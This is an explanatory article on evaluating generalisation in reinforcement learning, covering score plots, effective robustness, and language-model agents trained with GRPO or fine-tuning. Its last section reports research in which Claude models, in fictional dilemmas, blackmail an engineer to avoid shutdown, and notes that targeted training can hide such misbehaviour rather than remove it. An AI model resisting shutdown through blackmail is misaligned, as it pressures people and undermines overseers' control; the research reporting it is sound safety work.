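The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each game would need a *p*-value below 0.05/16 ≈ 0.003. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15 and so on, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold.

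Both corrections make real differences harder to detect, so a study with many comparisons needs more runs. Patterson and colleagues suggest narrowing the question instead. A researcher who changes one component of an algorithm can compare the versions with and without the change, and doesn't need to rank both against every other published method.

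## How should test scores be plotted against training scores?

A claim that one method generalises better than another depends on four scores, a training score and a test score for each method. The number grows quickly when a study has several methods, training-set sizes and runs. A scatter plot shows each agent's training and test scores as one point, which makes it easier to see where a difference comes from.

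### Drawing the plot

The horizontal axis shows the training score and the vertical axis shows the test score, in the same units and over the same range. Each run is one point, and a diagonal line marks where the two scores are equal. An agent that scores 0.98 on its training mazes and 0.65 on new ones sits at (0.98, 0.65). The gap between its scores is 0.33, which is the point's vertical distance below the diagonal. A point can also land slightly above the diagonal, by chance or because the test levels are easier.

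Each point needs a horizontal and a vertical error bar, because both scores come from a limited number of episodes. Plotting every run, not just the average, shows whether runs with higher training scores did better or worse on new levels.

The random floor adds two lines to the plot, a vertical one at the random agent's score on the training levels and a horizontal one at its score on the test levels. An agent below the horizontal line does worse than chance on new levels, however close it is to the diagonal. In the game Heist, Keshari's floor lines cross at (3.54, 3.15). The agents with the most training have average scores of (6.94, 3.00), far to the right of the vertical line and just below the horizontal one.

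### What each movement means

If a change in method moves a point straight up, the agent has improved on new levels but not on its training levels, where its score is unchanged. A move straight left also brings the point closer to the diagonal, but only because the agent has become worse at its training levels. If the point moves up and right, parallel to the diagonal, both scores have risen by the same amount.

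Kirk and colleagues describe the first two movements as the basic ways to raise a test score, and a method can combine them. They note that research not concerned with generalisation tends to rely on the second, implicitly assuming that a better training score will leave the gap unchanged. They also see some use in the leftward move, since a method that shrinks the gap but lowers the training score might work well alongside one that raises the training score. An experimenter would have to test whether the two methods work together.

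Most real changes affect both training and test scores. In Heist, replacing Keshari's standard network with the modified one moved the average (training, test) point from (7.14, 2.67) to (6.75, 3.34), which is 0.39 to the left and 0.67 up. The gap between the two scores shrank by 1.06, and more than a third of that came from the lower training score.

### CoinRun's points

The CoinRun study by Cobbe and colleagues reports enough results to draw the whole plot. Each pair below gives the percentage of training levels solved, then the percentage of new levels solved, averaged over five runs.

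| Training levels | Nature-CNN (smaller network) | Impala |
|---:|:---:|:---:|
| 100 | (99.5, 66.8) | (99.4, 66.6) |
| 500 | (97.9, 70.5) | (99.2, 80.3) |
| 1,000 | (95.7, 72.5) | (97.7, 84.8) |
| 2,000 | (92.7, 75.6) | (97.8, 90.9) |
| 4,000 | (90.2, 78.4) | (97.7, 95.9) |
| 8,000 | (88.9, 84.0) | (98.1, 97.3) |
| 12,000 | (89.1, 86.4) | (98.1, 97.5) |
| 16,000 | (89.2, 87.6) | (98.0, 97.8) |
| Unlimited | (90.9, 90.0) | (98.1, 98.3) |

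The smaller network starts far below the diagonal. Its point moves up and to the left as the training set grows to 8,000 levels, then climbs almost vertically until it nearly reaches the diagonal. An experimenter who picked the best of these nine results by training score would choose the agents trained on 100 levels, which have the lowest test score. The rank correlation between training and test scores is about −0.77, so choosing agents with higher training scores tends to select those with lower test scores.

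Impala's curve starts at almost the same point but rises nearly vertically. As the number of training levels increases from 1,000 to unlimited, its training score stays between 97.7% and 98.1% while its test score rises from 84.8% to 98.3%.

With 500 training levels, Impala's point lies almost directly above the smaller network's. But the relative difference in failure rates is larger on the training levels, where Impala fails 61% less often (0.84% against 2.15%), than on new levels, where it fails 33% less often (19.8% against 29.5%). A plot with axes stretched near 100% would make the horizontal difference look much larger. For someone who wants an agent to play new levels, the relevant difference is Impala's 9.7 extra successes per hundred on those levels.

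### Comparing agents at the same training score

Agents on the same vertical line in the plot have equal training scores, so any difference in their test scores is a difference in the gap between training and test. Comparing agents this way is called a *matched-score comparison*. It rules out the possibility that one agent did better on new levels only because it had learned its training levels more thoroughly.

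The CoinRun results allow a rough comparison of two networks with nearly equal training scores. The smaller network scores 97.9% in training with 500 levels, and Impala scores 97.8% with 2,000. Their test scores are 70.5% and 90.9%, a difference of about 20 points. But Impala trained on four times as many levels, and when both networks trained on 500, the difference was under 10 points. When both trained on 100 levels, their training scores also matched, and their test scores showed no clear difference.

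A better design trains both agents on the same levels and tests checkpoints throughout training. Each agent's checkpoints, joined in order, form a path across the plot. In the following invented example, three methods train on the same levels.

| Training steps | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 5 million | (0.60, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.56) |
| 10 million | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.95, 0.65) | (0.80, 0.72) |
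| 20 million | (0.95, 0.65) | (0.97, 0.65) | (0.95, 0.82) |

After 5 million steps, B has the best test score, so it would be the right choice if training had to stop there. But A later reaches the same combinations of training and test scores, so B learns faster without generalising better at a given training score. C learns its training levels no faster than A, but it generalises better, with a higher test score at every training score the two share.

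A path can also turn downwards, as it would for Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway agent in the two modes with faster vehicles. The checkpoints should come from regular intervals during training.

### When the method changes the training score

Matching agents by training score can be misleading. The method affects the training score, so agents with equal training scores may differ in other ways.

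Suppose that half of all runs explore well by luck and half explore badly. With the old method, lucky runs end with a training score of 0.80 and a test score of 0.70, and unlucky runs end with 0.60 and 0.50. A new method adds 0.20 to every run's training score and 0.10 to its test score, so lucky runs end with 1.00 and 0.80, and unlucky runs with 0.80 and 0.60. An experimenter who compares only runs with a training score of 0.80 is comparing the old method's lucky runs with the new method's unlucky ones. The new method then appears to do 0.10 worse on new levels, although it raised every run's test score by 0.10.

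Statisticians warn against adjusting for training score in this way because the choice of method affects that score. It is safer for the main comparison to train both methods on the same levels for the same number of steps and to include every run. A matched comparison can then help explain the result, but few runs can be matched if the methods' training scores hardly overlap.

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) studied simulated robots that see through a separately trained image encoder. Some encoders were more *disentangled*, meaning that they stored properties such as colour and position in separate numbers, and agents using them seemed to cope slightly better with new colours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers predicted the agents' success from how accurately each encoder revealed such properties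 and looked only at what the prediction left unexplained. This suggests that disentanglement did not help by itself, but if it helps by making an encoder more accurate, the adjustment would have removed that benefit too.

### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers use a similar plot, but with a fitted line instead of the diagonal. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test images on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a different set of images on the vertical axis. One such set, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to collect new test images by the same procedure as the originals.

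Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2, but models with higher standard accuracy also had higher accuracy there, and 78 models trained in ordinary ways lay almost exactly on one line. The researchers treat that line as the baseline. If β(*x*) is the accuracy it predicts for a model with standard accuracy *x*, a model's *effective robustness* is

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the changed images} - \beta(\text{standard accuracy}).$$

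In their example, one model scores 0.80 on standard images and 0.75 on changed ones, and another scores 0.90 and 0.76. If the line predicted 0.68 for the first and 0.80 for the second, the first would have an effective robustness of 0.07 and the second −0.04, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the changed images.

A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered images put models an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test with difficult video frames. But among models based on one common network, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore recommend also reporting *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the changed images when a method is added to a given model. A useful method should improve both measures.

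*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found equally tight lines for several other kinds of image. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the set, with both axes stretched near 0% and 100%. Different settings, longer training and more training images moved models along the line but not off it.

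The horizontal axis in the image plots is accuracy on *new* images from the usual source, which corresponds to the test score in CoinRun, not the training score. The image results are therefore consistent with CoinRun, where more training levels sharply raised test scores at the same or a lower training score. To measure effective robustness for game-playing agents, an experimenter would plot the score on new levels from the usual generator on the horizontal axis and the score on systematically different levels on the vertical axis. A plot of test score against training score has no baseline for measuring effective robustness, because the number of training levels changes the relation between the two scores.

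### When the line breaks down

In some image tests, the plotted scores do not fall along a line. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on new images from those hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate on images from a hospital not used in training.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same images more closely and found a line that slopes downwards. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most networks, the versions that were more accurate at familiar hospitals were less accurate at the unfamiliar one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions retrained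 for ten passes. An experimenter who traces checkpoints should therefore draw each agent's path separately. Choosing a model by its score under familiar conditions can also rule out the best ones for unfamiliar conditions.

A downward slope can occur when a clue helps in one set of conditions and misleads in the other, for example if the background of a photograph usually indicates the object but the new photographs swap the backgrounds. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse the correlation. In its experiments with satellite images, the correlation stayed positive if the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

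Even a good upward line may hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the changed test sets for groups of images that don't follow the line. They found some, sometimes containing over half the images, in which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that upward lines appear in many benchmarks because their test images lack the misleading clues they were supposed to contain. A tight line may therefore reflect the choice of test images as much as the models.

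A model that does unusually well on one changed set does not necessarily do so on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested the models' checkpoints on seven other collections of sentences. They removed the part of each score that performance on the original collection could predict, then correlated the remainders between pairs of collections. The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between models.

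### Has anyone tested this for reinforcement learning?

No published study appears to have fitted a baseline line for reinforcement-learning agents and measured effective robustness against it. Subramanian and colleagues say that evaluating generalisation has received much less attention than training agents to generalise. The closest test is a robot study by Träuble and colleagues, who trained 11,520 policies to reach for a cube or push it to a target.

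The policies trained with cubes of four colours. One test used colours that the image encoder had seen but the policy had not, and a harder test used colours that were new to both. Policies with higher rewards in training also tended to have higher rewards in the first test, for both reaching and pushing. In the harder test, this correlation disappeared. A much better predictor of success there was how accurately a small network could read properties such as the cube's position from the encoder's output when the colours were new. This check takes little compute.

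These are rank correlations, so they don't show whether the policies lay on a line. Nearly all the reaching policies also had almost perfect training scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with test scores. That can't fully explain the result on the harder test, since the same policies did show a correlation on the easier one.

Obstacle Tower, the climbing game with changeable visual themes, gives an example of what a plot for agents might look like. If the x-axis is the score on new towers and the y-axis is the score on new towers with a new theme, the four agents lie at (1.2, 0.6), (0.8, 0.6), (1.0, 0.6) and (3.4, 0.8). The points are almost level, but four are far too few to fit a baseline. Fitting one would take dozens of agents trained by ordinary methods, with different networks and amounts of training. Without that baseline, no one could say that a new method lies above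 the line.

### Should the headline be the gap or the test score?

A paper that leads with only one number can report either a point's height, which is the test score, or its distance from the diagonal, which shows the gap between training and test scores. Kirk and colleagues make a case for each.

Kirk and colleagues begin their argument for the gap between training and test scores with the difference between benchmarks and real uses. In supervised learning, the test often resembles the intended use, so the test score is the right measure. Reinforcement-learning benchmarks are often very unlike the tasks people eventually want agents to do, and scores can depend heavily on tuning. A researcher may then care less about the score in a particular game than about how well a method carries over what it learns. They imagine a user choosing between algorithm A, with a higher test score, and algorithm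 B, with a much smaller gap. The user may prefer B for a new setting because its performance after deployment is less likely to fall far below its performance in training.

However, the gap between training and test scores has known weaknesses. For example, a random agent has a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge methods mainly by test scores on benchmarks for specific problems, such as visual distractions or rare rewards. They would use the gap as a second measure, to break ties and to inform users who need strong assurance more than the highest expected score.

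A user who needs assurance has only limited reason to prefer the agent with the smaller gap between training and test scores. Suppose agent A scores 0.95 in training and 0.80 on new levels, while agent B scores 0.75 and 0.72. If the test levels represent the intended use, A is better by 0.08 and its larger gap does the user no harm. B becomes attractive only if the user has no suitable test levels and must predict performance from the training score. That prediction relies on B's gap staying small under untested conditions, and the results from image classifiers, language models and robots give little reason to assume this.

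Predictability also depends on how much the gap varies. An algorithm that always loses 0.15 on new levels is more predictable than one that usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 0.60, even if the second has the smaller average gap. On the plot, the first algorithm's runs cluster tightly below the diagonal, while the second's lie mostly on it, with a few far below. The lowest points show the worst test scores, which matter most to a user who needs assurance about performance on new levels.

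## Does the problem also affect language-model agents?

Language-model agents can also score well in the environments they trained in and badly elsewhere. Testing for this is harder than with mazes or video games because the agent has learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and a new environment can change the available actions as well as the layout.

### From levels to tasks

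A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can use it as an agent's policy by giving it a written task and a text observation, and it then writes an action such as "open fridge".

The equivalent of a level is a *task*, such as one customer's request in a simulated online shop. Most of the studies below train agents with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO. The agent attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares the return *R~i~* of each attempt with those of the others:

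$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive *A~i~* more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *A~i~* is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight succeed, every return equals the mean, so every *A~i~* is zero and the reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour. As in the mazes, once the agent has a perfect training score, further training on the same reward doesn't push it towards a more general skill.

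Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish tests on held-out *tasks* in the environment where the agent trained from tests in held-out *environments*, where the goals, observations and actions may all be different. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, also lists unseen tools as a separate kind of test. For an agent trained in an online shop, a new request would be a held-out task, a new search filter would be an unseen tool, and a simulated kitchen would be a held-out environment.

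Researchers compare the agent's score in each environment with the score the same model got there before reinforcement learning. They don't subtract the agent's score in the kitchen from its score in the shop, because one environment may be harder than the other. An agent that scores 30% in a new environment has improved if the model scored 20% there before training, but has lost ability if the model scored 40%.

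### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using five environments: WebShop (buying products), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game *Minecraft*), ALFWorld (doing household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

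They first tested held-out tasks within each environment, split into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. By this test, the agents generalise very well. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B agent's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard tasks.

The researchers then trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table shows how much each score changed from its level before training, in points out of 100. Even the "same environment" scores come from held-out tasks.

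| Trained in | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of other four | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of other four |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 | +72.56 | +6.29 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 | +18.13 | +4.69 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 | +59.38 | −0.66 |
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 | +78.62 | +4.91 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 | +24.72 | +1.40 |

On average, the 7B agents gained 41 points in the environment where they trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The size of an agent's gain in its training environment did not reliably predict its gain in the others. Of these agents, the one trained on ALFWorld gained the most in its training environment, but its average gain in other environments was less than half that of the agent trained on TextCraft.

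These averages combine large gains and large losses. Training the 7B model in SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1 but lowered its ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. In one example Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the SearchQA agent searched for the key details, a skill that is useful for shopping in WebShop but not for the household tasks in ALFWorld.

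The BabyAI agent's average loss comes mostly from WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues think that because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, the agent comes to depend on the list and struggles without one. The drop probably wasn't a fluke of one training run, because WebShop scores also fell when the researchers took agents already trained in TextCraft, ALFWorld or SearchQA and trained them further in BabyAI. The TextCraft agent's score fell the most, from 38.3 to 23.0. But dependence on the list can't fully explain the drop, because the 3B model saw the same lists and BabyAI training raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

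TextCraft's rank as a training environment also differed between the two models. Training on it had the best average effect on the other environments for the 7B model and the worst for the 3B. Some of this may be noise. The published table doesn't report the spread between runs, and the TextCraft and BabyAI tests have only 100 and 90 tasks, although each agent attempted every task eight times.

### Agents that think before they act

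Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before each action, which takes time and computing power. Liu and colleagues found that, in some cases, whether the written reasoning helps depends entirely on where the developer tests the agent.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in one of four environments and tested it in the others. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets. Each score averages the last four training checkpoints, and they repeated every experiment three times. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two of the comparisons.

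| Trained in | Tested in | Before training | With thinking | Without thinking |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 14.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 20.0 | 9.2 |
| | WebShop | 38.3 | 34.0 | 25.8 |
| | SciWorld | 18.0 | 13.0 | 7.8 |

A developer who looked only at the training environment would turn thinking off in both cases, gaining 4 points in ALFWorld and 25 in Sokoban. But the agent without thinking did worse in every other environment. Testing on held-out tasks would not have prevented this mistake, because the ALFWorld scores already come from tasks the agent had not trained on.

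These are the two clearest of seven comparisons. In four others, thinking raised both the score in the training environment and the average score elsewhere, so either score would have led to the same choice. In the last, where the agent trained in WebShop, the version without thinking did better on both. The paper also describes some losses as falls of more than 200%, which is impossible under its formula because a success rate can't drop below zero.

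It isn't clear how much of the loss comes from training. The researchers turned thinking off during both training and testing, and they give only one starting score for each environment. An agent may need to reason in an unfamiliar environment regardless of how it was trained. Testing the untrained model without thinking would separate the effect of training from the effect of turning thinking off.

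Some of the "unseen" environments had also been used to prepare the models for the experiment. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers trained two better starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other learned from example episodes in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. A low WebShop score after further training therefore partly measures forgetting. In environments not used in this preparation, thinking gave the higher score in only four of seven cases. The evidence that thinking preserves existing skills is stronger than the evidence that it helps in new environments.

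### Irrelevant details in the observations

The same team tried adding useless details, such as the blue paint on a wall, to the observations in about half of the training episodes. They left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. This resembles the use of random coloured rectangles in the CoinRun experiments.

For the first starting point, the extra details barely changed the ALFWorld agent's score in ALFWorld, which went from 73.0 to 73.5. Its score rose from 15.2 to 23.8 in WebShop but fell from 14.0 to 11.2 in Sokoban. The Sokoban agent's score rose by 0.7 points in Sokoban and from 15.0 to 24.8 in WebShop. Across all the experiments, the extra details raised 11 of 15 scores in environments other than the training one, lowered three and left one unchanged. Testing only in the training environment would have shown almost no benefit from them.

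Even so, 24.8 is well below the 34.4 the model scored in WebShop before this training. The details reduced the damage from training in a different environment but did not eliminate it.

Liu and colleagues tried the method because their best training environments had long observations and required many steps. Realism seemed to matter less. An agent trained in Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, scored 13.0 in SciWorld, while one trained in ALFWorld, whose tasks resemble SciWorld's, scored 10.0. The comparison covered only four environments, so many other differences between them could explain the ranking, and the researchers call this part of their evidence indicative.

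### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can also read images.

In one card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the new rule was included in the instructions. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to cities around the world.

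| What changed in the test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, scenes described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, scenes shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

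The two rows on directions give the percentage of individual steps that were correct. A score of 1.3% is probably too low to result from poor navigation alone, and suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions. The percentages in the last row match 3, 14 and 2 successful routes out of 18, so the supervised model's decline there could be a difference of one route.

Reinforcement learning also relied on earlier supervised fine-tuning and repeated feedback. Both methods started from a model that had received some supervised fine-tuning. In the text version of the card game, every attempt to skip that step failed because the original model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. Reinforcement learning failed too when the starting model had received too much supervised training. The reinforcement-learning agents could revise their answers after feedback from a checking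 program. With ten rounds of checking, training raised the score under the new card values by 5.99 points, but with one round the gain was only 0.48 points.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) later challenged this comparison, attributing much of the supervised models' failure to unchanging instructions in the training data. If face cards count as 10 in every training example, the model can ignore the sentence that states the rule, just as a CoinRun agent can ignore a coin that never moves. When trained on varied instructions and examples that included step-by-step reasoning, supervised models matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

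Training length also affects how well a method appears to generalise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training subject can fall early in supervised fine-tuning and then recover. An experimenter who stops during the dip would conclude that the method generalises badly. The paper also notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning.

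Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the amount of training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and other subjects. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question, while the usual supervised dataset had one correct answer per question. A supervised model trained on one answer per question, taken from the reinforcement-learning model, matched that model's score of 74.8 on MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the supervised model scored 19.4 and the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7.

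An experimenter who looked only at MATH-500 would have called the two models equal. But part of their difference on MMLU-Pro may come from the format of the answers. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing should earn about 10%. A supervised model trained on a different model's answers scored 1.1%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format. On a planning test, the supervised model trained on the reinforcement-learning model's answers scored 58.0, compared with 50.1 for the reinforcement-learning model.

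Hou and colleagues then used more examples for supervised fine-tuning. With about 39,000 correct answers, the same number that reinforcement learning had produced, the average score outside mathematics came close to that of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 *incorrect* answers closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of them contained useful intermediate steps. Training on a dataset with 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model worked even better.

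This weakens the claim that imitation merely memorises, but it does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary. The best supervised models learned mainly from answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Someone without such a model would need another source of equally suitable examples.

### Near-perfect scores until the tools changed

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on agents that use software tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples of simple calculations and questions about places. Both methods reached near-perfect success rates when the tools and instructions stayed the same.

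The researchers then changed one part of the environment at a time. They replaced tool names with random identifiers, made a tool return nothing, or kept a tool's familiar name but wrote in its description that the agent must not use it. In another test, a tool that had multiplied numbers by 0.5 multiplied them by 0.1 instead, and its description stated the new factor. An agent can adjust by reading the description, but it will get the wrong answer if it relies on its memory of the old tool.

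Both kinds of agent got worse, but in different ways. Supervised agents tended to rely on familiar names and sequences of actions. Reinforcement-learning agents understood the descriptions better but were poor at recognising when a task had no solution. Lv and colleagues attribute this weakness to the reward, which they say taught the agents to pursue an answer. They measured refusals separately; a success rate on solvable tasks would have left them out.

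### Tasks that the model had already read

A task kept out of reinforcement learning may still have been on a web page in the model's pretraining data, along with its answer. This is called *contamination*, and unlike leakage through tuning, it can happen before the experimenter has made any decision.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. The same training did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

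To check for memorisation, they gave each model the first 60% of a problem and asked it to continue. The Qwen model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of the text. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the Qwen model, it reproduced the missing text exactly for none of the 100 problems.

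Newer problems might be harder to guess for other reasons, but two editions of the same American competition, AIME, allow a closer comparison. The model completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025.

Wu and colleagues explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Random updates can still push the probability back up when it falls below the lower limit, but the upper limit never causes a push back down. Tokens that were already likely, such as those in memorised answers, therefore tend to become more likely. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel.

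The standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's scores, so some of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came largely from the model adapting to that format. Experimenters should therefore test the starting model with the prompt that works best for it as well as the one used in training.

The researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, so that the problems could not have been in any model's training data. They trained the Qwen model on 700 expressions and held out 300. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

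This supports the contamination explanation but doesn't prove it. Arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their age, and the researchers rewarded them differently, giving partial credit for answers close to the right one. The model's completions of unfinished problems are more direct evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500. Hou and colleagues' starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, also completed 21.2% of those problems exactly, so the tie at 74.8 may partly reflect memorisation.

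Fresh tasks prevent a model from recalling the exact answer, but it may still know the general method from pretraining. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents learn from experience, uses unfamiliar environments because an agent's improvement at a familiar kind of task may come from knowledge it already had. Designers who want to test whether an agent can learn new rules have to invent the rules as well as the tasks.

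### Training on cases that resemble the test

Most of the experiments so far used open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the training of Anthropic's Claude models. In that paper, the score measures misbehaviour, so lower is better.

In the test, a model faces a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it made experiments quicker, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

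Training on about 10,000 such responses reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. Responses that also discussed the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations, even though the problem looked nearly solved on the test. The researchers warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

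The researchers got better results from conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. This dataset looked much less like the test and contained only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the largest set of dilemmas, but it reduced misbehaviour on the test by as much as that set did. It also gave the best overall result in the audit. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

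Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

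One experiment used reinforcement learning throughout. The original training consisted mainly of chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers added descriptions of tools to some of these chats and varied the background instructions. Misbehaviour on the dilemmas then fell slightly but significantly faster during training. Like the painted wall in ALFWorld, the tools were irrelevant to the task but made the training conditions more varied.

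A model's earlier training can also change how it generalises from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents.
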